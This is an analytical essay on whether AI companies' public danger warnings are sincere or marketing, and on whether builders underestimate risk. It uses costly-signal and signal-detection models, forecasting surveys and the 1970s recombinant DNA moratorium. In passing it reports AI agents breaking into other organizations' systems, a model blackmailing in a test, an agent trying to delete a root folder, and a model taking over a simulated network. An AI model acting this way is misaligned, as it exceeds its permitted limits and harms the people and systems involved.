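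Regulation provoked by a warning can also hit the company that gave it. The export order that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 barred even allied cyber defenders from using the models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Sacks wrote at the time that Anthropic was responsible for fixing any gap in Fable's guardrails because it had itself promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon. Anthropic may still have meant its warnings to produce rules that favored it, but if so, the plan went badly wrong in June.

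### Slowing the competition

Developers can also direct warnings at each other. A company that would like to slow down may be afraid to do so alone, and by warning publicly it can signal to competitors that it would slow down if they did. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and Altman and Musk said they agreed.

Companies that only wanted a break from an expensive race might behave the same way. Leading developers that slow down together keep their lead and spend less, especially if smaller competitors have to slow down too. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese state media described Anthropic's position as a response to Chinese competition but conceded that AI needs monitoring. President Trump called the executives' concerns a hoax.

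Telling the two motives apart requires looking at whether a developer slows down before its competitors commit to anything. OpenAI's pauses after the attack on Hugging Face count in its favor on this test. The campaigner Max Tegmark thinks Anthropic fails it. According to DMNews, he complained on the day of the share offering that the company's leaders warn in public about self-improving AI systems but boast to investors in private that their work on such systems is a competitive advantage.

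If Tegmark is right, Anthropic is guilty of hypocrisy, but probably not of making up the capability. A company that knew its warnings about self-improving AI were unfounded would also be deceiving its investors. Critics sometimes make both accusations as if they supported each other, but hypocrisy requires that the company's leaders believe what they say about the technology, and making up a capability usually means that they don't.

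### Caution that turned out to be unnecessary

A sincere developer that acts on small probabilities of great harm will give many warnings about harms that never happen. On this explanation, which is roughly how Brundage defended the GPT-2 decision, false alarms are a normal result of good policy and require no hidden motive.

Some of these warnings date back years, which is evidence that they are sincere. Amodei warned the Senate about biological weapons in July 2023, and the same year he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both came more than three years before Anthropic sold shares to the public. But the company was already raising money from private investors in 2023, so some financial motive already existed.

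Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Someone who has quit has less reason to advertise the employer's products, so his statement is good evidence that some people at the company believe the warnings. It doesn't show that the warnings are right, or that the managers who decide when to publish them share those employees' motives.

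How a company uses its resources may be more informative than what its staff say. Anthropic told investors that safety work was "resource-intensive" and that its returns were unclear. In a sample week in July, it used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research on safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. This is too much to be purely for show, since few outsiders would have noticed if the figure had been 3%. It is also much less than one might expect from a company that thinks humanity could be at stake. Computing power is a crude measure, though, because some safety research depends more on staff.

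Changes in a developer's precautions can also be evidence of its motives. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos that refused fewer legitimate requests, and it said its safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*). If danger were the company's main selling point, it would be odd to make the product seem less dangerous weeks before selling shares. A cautious company should relax safeguards that block harmless questions as it learns more, but companies also do this when customers complain.

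### What withholding a model reveals

A company that gives up something valuable because of a danger is more believable than one that only warns of it. Economists call such a sacrifice a costly signal, which is credible because a sender who did not mean it would not find the sacrifice worthwhile.

Suppose that by withholding a model, a developer gains publicity worth g and pays a cost c, mostly in lost sales. An insincere developer, which doesn't believe in the danger, withholds the model only if g is greater than c. A sincere developer also values the harm it expects to prevent, at v, so it withholds the model if g + v is greater than c. Withholding therefore distinguishes the two only if

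**g < c < g + v**

With g = 5 and v = 10, both developers withhold the model if doing so costs 3, and outsiders learn nothing about which kind they are dealing with. If withholding costs 12, the insincere developer releases the model because withholding it would mean a loss of 7, while the sincere one withholds it and comes out ahead by 3. If withholding costs 20, both release the model, so a developer that releases it may have believed its own warning but valued preventing the expected harm less than the lost sales.

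In practice, outsiders can only guess how much a developer gains from publicity. Suppose they initially think that g is equally likely to be 5 or 14, and that the developer is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If withholding the model costs 12, a sincere developer withholds it in either case, and an insincere one does so only if g is 14. Outsiders who see the developer withhold the model should then raise their probability that it is sincere from one half to two thirds, which is a real change but far from proof.

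Competitors make it harder for a developer to show that it is sincere. If a rival has already published a similar model, withholding prevents little harm, and v might fall from 10 to 2. Withholding is then informative only when it costs between 5 and 7, instead of between 5 and 15. At a cost of 12, for example, even the sincere developer releases its model.

"Sincere" here means only that the developer believes the danger is real. The developer may be wrong, and it may care about the danger purely because an attack using its model would ruin its business.

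### What each developer gave up

The table applies the model to the main decisions. The last column is a judgment, because no developer has published the sales it lost.

| Decision | What the developer gave up | What it gained or kept | Evidence of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays the full GPT-2, 2019 | Little or no revenue; goodwill among some researchers | Worldwide press coverage | Weak |
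| OpenAI withholds GPT-3's weights, 2020 | Open access for researchers | Revenue from paid access | Very weak |
| OpenAI admits DALL-E 2 users slowly, 2022 | Several months of faster growth | Time to improve its filters; paying users from July | Weak |
| OpenAI withholds Voice Engine, 2024 | Sales of customized voices | Sales of preset voices from the same model | Weak to moderate |
| Anthropic adds safeguards to Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Some legitimate requests; extra computing | Sales of the model | Weak |
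| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April to June 2026 | About two months of general sales; up to $100 million in free use | Publicity; close ties with about 50 important organizations | Moderate, but disputed |
| OpenAI pauses training and cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Weeks of training; a release planned for October | Lower risk of another damaging incident | Fairly strong |

GPT-3 is the clearest case in which withholding a model's weights tells us nothing about whether the developer believed the model was dangerous, because OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and probably made more money by keeping the weights private. The limits it placed on customers were slightly better evidence, because OpenAI turned away some people who would have paid.

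Mythos Preview is the hardest case to judge. The $100 million in free use was worth little more than one day's sales at Anthropic's April revenue, and it presumably cost the company less than $100 million to provide. Anthropic also admitted in its prospectus that it had underestimated its need for computing power. A company short of computing power loses less by limiting the number of users, though there is no public evidence that Anthropic limited access for this reason.

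The lost sales were probably a larger sacrifice. At about $40 billion a year, Anthropic's revenue over two months would be about $6.7 billion. If a public release would have raised that by 10%, the restriction cost the company about $670 million. The 10% is a guess, and the true figure may be lower because many buyers would have switched from other Claude models.

A small rise in Anthropic's value from the publicity would have offset even this loss. At the February valuation of $380 billion, a 0.2% rise would have been worth $760 million to its owners. If the publicity instead made investors nervous and lowered the company's value, the restriction is good evidence of sincerity. Nobody has measured the effect, so Altman and Marcus can't show that the restriction was marketing, and the lost sales alone don't rule it out.

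Anthropic's motive for ending the restriction is just as ambiguous. Dianne Na Penn, a product manager at the company, told Fortune (2026) that it released Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its guardrails. That explanation is consistent with real caution, but also with the company having got all the attention it wanted and now needing the revenue.

OpenAI's decisions to pause in the summer and fall of 2026 are more convincing because the publicity was bad. The company had to admit that its agents had broken into other organizations' systems, which was unlikely to attract customers, and it gave up training time and a planned release. An insincere developer would have had much less reason to do this. But by then OpenAI was facing angry victims and government scrutiny, and another incident could have been very expensive. The pauses are strong evidence that OpenAI thought the danger was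 real, but weaker evidence that it would have accepted the same losses if the danger had threatened only other people.

The government's suspension of Fable 5 cost Anthropic 18 days of sales, but it does not belong in the table. Anthropic did not choose the suspension, so it is not evidence of what the company believed.

### Mixed motives and true warnings

Most decisions in a large company have more than one motive. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive quoted by Axios in March 2026, thought executives made dark predictions partly to raise money and partly to justify their companies' existence, with probably "a little part ego" as well. A researcher may write a warning out of fear, a lawyer may approve it to limit liability, and a publicist may put the most frightening number in the first paragraph. That could explain why the web summary of Anthropic's espionage report was more dramatic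 than the report itself, even if no one meant to deceive.

Executives may also not fully understand their own motives. Someone who believes that AI is dangerous, and that the world is safer if a careful company builds it first, will see raising money, winning customers and warning the public as serving the same cause. Axios attributed roughly this belief to Amodei. Even a sincere belief of this kind can make a person too ready to accept evidence of danger that also makes the product look good.

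A warning can be true even when the developer has a motive to exaggerate, and a sincere developer can be mistaken. Whether Sunday closing laws reduced drunkenness does not depend on whether bootleggers profited from them. Anthropic stood to gain if people believed that Mythos Preview could attack computer networks, and the AI Security Institute later watched the model take over a simulated network.

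A developer's motives matter most when outsiders cannot examine the evidence. In April 2026, outsiders could check very little about Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's financial interest was a good reason to believe somewhat less than it claimed. That interest mattered less once software maintainers had received the reports and could assess the flaws themselves.

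## What the cases show about builder optimism

Even a developer with no motive to exaggerate can misjudge a danger. A false alarm's weight as evidence against builder optimism depends on which dangers developers failed to warn about, and those are much harder to identify.

### The psychology behind the hypothesis

The idea that builders are too optimistic draws on research into how people judge their own future. In a 1980 study, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates'. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Any one student may have been right, but the average student can't have better chances than the class average. The size of the effect depended partly on how controllable an event seemed.

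In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) studied people who expect to succeed more often than the odds warrant. She predicted that people would be overconfident even in games of chance if the game resembled a test of skill, for example because it was familiar or they were closely involved. In one experiment, people cut cards against either a confident or a nervous competitor, whose manner could not affect the cards. AI developers know their models well and work on them for months, so on this theory they could easily overestimate their ability to keep a model under control.

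Later research casts doubt on part of Langer's theory. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the result they wanted. But choice was only one of the factors Langer proposed. Two others, familiarity and involvement, matter more for AI developers.

*Egocentrism and focalism in unrealistic optimism (and pessimism)* offers a different explanation for results like Weinstein's. People who compare themselves with the average person think mainly about their own chances, so they believe they are less likely than average to suffer a rare misfortune but more likely to suffer a common one. If companies make the same mistake, we would expect them to be too optimistic about catastrophes and too pessimistic about everyday faults.

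Weinstein's students compared their own risks with other people's, and someone can underestimate their relative risk while exaggerating the danger overall. An AI company may likewise overestimate the chance that AI will cause a disaster, yet underestimate the chance that its own model will be responsible. It would then warn loudly about the technology but take weak precautions itself. False alarms about AI in general are weak evidence against this version of builder optimism.

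### Measuring two kinds of mistake

Signal detection theory distinguishes how well people can recognize a danger from how readily they warn of one. Applied to AI, it assumes that a developer forms an impression of how dangerous each system is and gives a warning if that impression is strong enough. Dangerous systems make a stronger impression on average, but some harmless ones look worse than some dangerous ones, so any cutoff will miss some dangerous systems, flag some harmless ones, or both.

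Let H be the share of dangerous systems that developers warn about, and F the share of harmless systems that they warn about. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It is zero for a share of one half, positive for larger shares and negative for smaller ones. The theory then uses two measures:

**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]**

The first, d′, measures discrimination. It is zero if developers warn about harmless systems as often as about dangerous ones. The second, c, is the criterion, or cutoff, which is positive if developers lean toward silence and negative if they lean toward warning.

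Suppose developers build 40 systems, of which 10 are dangerous, and give 12 warnings.

| | Dangerous systems | Harmless systems |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 6 | 6 (false alarms) |
| No warning | 4 (misses) | 24 |
| Total | 10 | 30 |

These developers lean toward silence, even though half of their warnings are false, which many people would call alarmism. They warn about 60% of dangerous systems (H = 0.6) and 20% of harmless ones (F = 0.2), so z(H) is about 0.25 and z(F) about −0.84. That makes sensitivity, d′, about 1.09 and the criterion, c, about +0.29, where a positive c indicates a bias against warning. They give as many false alarms as correct warnings only because harmless systems are three times as common as dangerous ones.

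Whether developers are too quiet depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A cutoff of +0.29 would be best if a miss were about 2.2 times as bad. If a miss is ten times as bad, the best cutoff is the natural logarithm of (30/10) × (1/10), divided by d′, or about −1.10. Developers using that cutoff would warn about nearly all the dangerous systems and about 21 of the 30 harmless ones. More than two thirds of their warnings would be false. But if each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 10, their mistakes would total about 26, compared with 46 at the +0.29 cutoff.

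Even a cutoff that is much too high does not prove builder optimism, because developers might estimate the risks correctly but care too little about harm to other people. The cutoff describes only what developers do, and they would stay silent in either case.

The calculation also requires knowing how many dangers the developers missed. Suppose that three of the four missed dangers never come to light, so observers count 7 dangerous systems and 33 harmless ones. They would calculate a criterion of about −0.08, which would make the developers look slightly too ready to warn, even though their behavior had not changed.

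### How far one false alarm should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose an observer is 70% confident that builder optimism is true, and picks one system at random to examine. The observer thinks the chance of finding a false alarm is 0.3 if the hypothesis is true and 0.5 if it is false. If the system does turn out to be a false alarm, the observer's confidence should fall to

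**(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.21 / 0.36 ≈ 58%**

A second false alarm would lower it to about 46%, but only if the two were independent. The real cases are not fully independent, since several people who worked on the GPT-2 announcement later moved to Anthropic.

A miss has the opposite effect. If a miss has a probability of 0.6 under builder optimism and 0.3 otherwise, a single miss after the first false alarm would raise the observer's confidence in builder optimism from 58% to about 74%, higher than it was at the start. OpenAI's lack of warning before the attack on Hugging Face was a miss.

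These probabilities are invented, and the real ones are probably closer together for most of the cases. GPT-2 is the closest to a clear false alarm. If a company said only that it couldn't rule out a danger, later finding no danger should hardly change the observer's confidence.

A company might also underestimate a danger privately and exaggerate it in public to attract attention. If the exaggeration raised the chance of a false alarm under builder optimism from 0.3 to 0.45, and the other figure stayed at 0.5, the first false alarm would lower the observer's confidence only to about 68%.

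### Famous alarms and silent misses

Most people hear about a false alarm because it made a good story, not because they picked a system at random. Suppose developers have built ten systems, and the observer will hear about a false alarm if there has been one. With the same probabilities as before, and assuming the systems are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 97% if builder optimism is true and 99.9% if it is false. Hearing about one should therefore lower the observer's confidence in builder optimism only from 70% to about 69%. To learn more, the observer would have to find out how many of the ten systems had false alarms.

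False alarms are easier to remember than missed dangers because developers announce them. A missed danger goes uncounted if it does no visible harm or its victims never learn what happened. A late report, like OpenAI's on the Australian break-in, can also temporarily make a developer's record look better than it is.

A history of famous warnings is also a biased sample of developers' judgments, because it leaves out every system that a developer released without a warning, including any that were dangerous.

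The bias can also run in the opposite direction, because a miss that does serious damage gets at least as much attention as a false alarm, as the attack on Hugging Face did, while nobody writes about a developer that correctly judged its model harmless. A fair test would list every system a developer had built and have outsiders assess each one later. System cards are a start, since companies also publish them for models they consider fairly safe, but a card depends on which tests the developer chose and includes little about accidents before release.

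### Strangers and the developer's own controls

Builders may overestimate misuse by strangers and underestimate failures of their own controls. This narrower hypothesis fits the best-known cases fairly well. The announcements of GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview were mainly about what other people might do with the models, while the attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own tests. Langer's theory would also predict this pattern, because developers are closely involved in their own controls but not in a criminal's plans.

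Each half of the hypothesis has exceptions. Developers were often right about misuse, since people did misuse GPT-3 and image generators. Developers also published alarming results about their own models, such as those from Anthropic's blackmail test.

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who had built products based on AI agents. Many of them knew that their controls could fail. Eight worried that an agent would break the rules in its instructions, and one said that such constraints "are not really constraints". Ten raised the risk that the tools and data an agent uses could be attacked or damaged. One security team had caught an agent trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains all the other files on a computer.

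The developers were most aware of the failures closest to their own work and thought less about wider consequences, such as lost jobs and users' privacy. This is almost the reverse of what the narrower hypothesis predicts. They gave priority to risks that threatened a product's performance or sales, and hesitated over precautions that would delay the product or make it less useful.

Lee and colleagues found that the available controls often worked by limiting the freedom to act that made an agent valuable. The developers also had no reliable way to test whether a control worked. People in this position may know about a danger but leave it partly unsolved because solving it would spoil the product. This looks just like optimism to an outsider, but convincing the developers that the risk was real would not solve the problem.

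These interviews are limited evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. All the participants worked at one company, which is not known for building the most capable models, and the researchers had recruited people with experience handling risks. Still, OpenAI seems to have behaved somewhat similarly before the attack on Hugging Face, since it had recognized a danger but misjudged where it lay.

### Safety researchers and their colleagues

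AI builders hold very different views of risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and people in industry averaged 3.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The two groups averaged 1.29 and 2.71, respectively, on the statement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

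If the safety researchers are right, many people in industry are too optimistic, as the hypothesis of builder optimism predicts. But a survey of opinions can't show who is right. It also can't show that building AI makes people complacent, since people who worry about AI are more likely to choose a career in safety.

The groups were also small. About 10 participants were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program, and about 18 worked in industry. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted took part. The survey did not cover executives as a separate group, so it does not directly compare a company's safety staff with the people who run it.

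A company whose staff disagree this much could easily be both too worried and too careless. Its safety researchers might write an alarming system card while engineers on another team accidentally connect a test to the internet. These mistakes would seem contradictory to an outsider who assumed everyone there thought alike.

Some executives share their staff's worries about AI. Amodei warned the Senate about biological weapons, and Altman has also warned publicly about AI. But executives also set budgets and release dates, and someone who sincerely worries about a distant catastrophe can still be too optimistic about next month's test.

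### Forecasts of progress

Builders might also overestimate what a current model can do while underestimating how fast models will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected useful evidence on the second point, though mostly from people outside the leading companies.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters to predict events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the progress AI made on four tests, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For one of these results, a gold-medal performance in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

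The participants were not simply pessimistic about technology, since they had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

Later forecasts by other groups of experts also often underestimated the pace of AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model in 2026 would solve 14% of a set of difficult programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that 33% was 5 of 15 problems and that earlier models had between them already solved 3 of the 15, so the jump was smaller than the percentages make it seem.

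In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the longest software tasks that models would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on May 8, before the survey had closed.

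Forecasts for 2025 were better. The median predictions in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were close to the results on most tests. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. The leaders of AI companies had mostly expected slightly faster progress. When they said something would happen in six months, it typically happened in six to 18. Todd found that he had also underestimated progress, so his conclusion does not seem self-serving.

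Some other forecasters outside the companies also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, described AI automating its own development within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

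The idea that people underestimate the pace of progress fits outside experts better than company leaders. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of experts' forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. If builders were generally less worried than outsiders, one would expect the reverse.

But a company that sells AI has a strong incentive to predict that its products will soon be much better, and it can do so while underestimating the harm they will cause. In the 2022 tournament, the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks to humanity, so being right about a benchmark is not a good reason to trust someone's view of catastrophe.

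In biology, the two kinds of judgment can differ widely. In one survey, most experts thought AI would not match top virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 already matched them on a written test. The experts had underestimated the model's ability to answer questions.

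Forecasters made the opposite mistake when they predicted how much language models would help the beginners in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median virologist expected 40% of beginners with language models to complete the core tasks and the median superforecaster expected 16%, but only 5.2% did. The virologists knew the work best and were the furthest off, although only 17 of them took part and the differences between the groups were uncertain. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for someone who has never done it.

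A developer could make both mistakes, first underestimating how fast a model will improve and then inferring too much uplift from its surprising test scores. This would explain some false alarms without assuming a marketing motive.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists warned about their own technology in 1974. They had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms, and to insert it into living cells. By the summer of 1973, a team that included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had given the common bacterium *E. coli* genes for antibiotic resistance. Several scientists at a conference that summer asked the president of the National Academy of Sciences to address the risks, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. He asked the biochemist Paul Berg for advice.

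In 1974, Berg's committee asked researchers everywhere to temporarily stop certain experiments. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these involved animal tumor viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or drug-resistant. Cohen and Boyer signed the appeal, so the warning came partly from inventors of the technique. Scientists feared that harmless microbes might become able to cause cancer or untreatable infections, but they had very little data.

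Everyone observed the moratorium. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided that the research should continue under strict rules.

The feared harm did not occur. Twenty years later, *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reported that scientists now overwhelmingly agreed with those who had seen no risk. Researchers had carried out millions of experiments without any documented danger to public health. Precautions do not explain this record well, because governments had gradually relaxed the rules. By 1995, most such experiments were unregulated, and students at good high schools were doing some of them.

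Berg and Singer still defended the caution. They argued that the scientists' openness had helped avoid restrictive national laws, and that the early rules worked well because officials could loosen them as evidence came in. Both had helped raise the alarm, so they had a reason to defend it. But the moratorium was sensible even without those political benefits. It delayed some experiments by less than a year, the feared harm was enormous, and nobody undermined it by continuing the experiments.

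James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, had also signed the appeal and came to regret it. Distillations, a history of science magazine, quotes him calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response". If later opinion is correct, he was right that the danger was slight, but this does not show that anyone could have known it in 1974.

MIRI's *New report* (2015) notes that people sometimes cite Asilomar as a case of scientists identifying a danger early and preventing it, and introduces a study of whether that story is true. If there was almost no danger, the meeting can't have prevented much harm. The meeting is better evidence that scientists can agree on a pause and then end it when they learn more. AI developers have a harder task, because they compete for customers and can't count on everyone else to stop.

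The moratorium shows that builders can overestimate the risks of what they build, so they aren't always optimistic. We can't infer much from it about how often this happens, because Asilomar is famous partly for being unusual. Time found only one earlier example of such self-policing, in 1939, when physicists responded to a real danger by asking their colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that might help Germany.

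The scientists at Asilomar overestimated both the danger of recombinant DNA and how soon it would lead to useful products, which suggests that some builders simply think their technology is more powerful than it is. That would explain OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 and company leaders' slightly early forecasts, but not the summer of 2026, when AI agents did things their developers had not prepared for.
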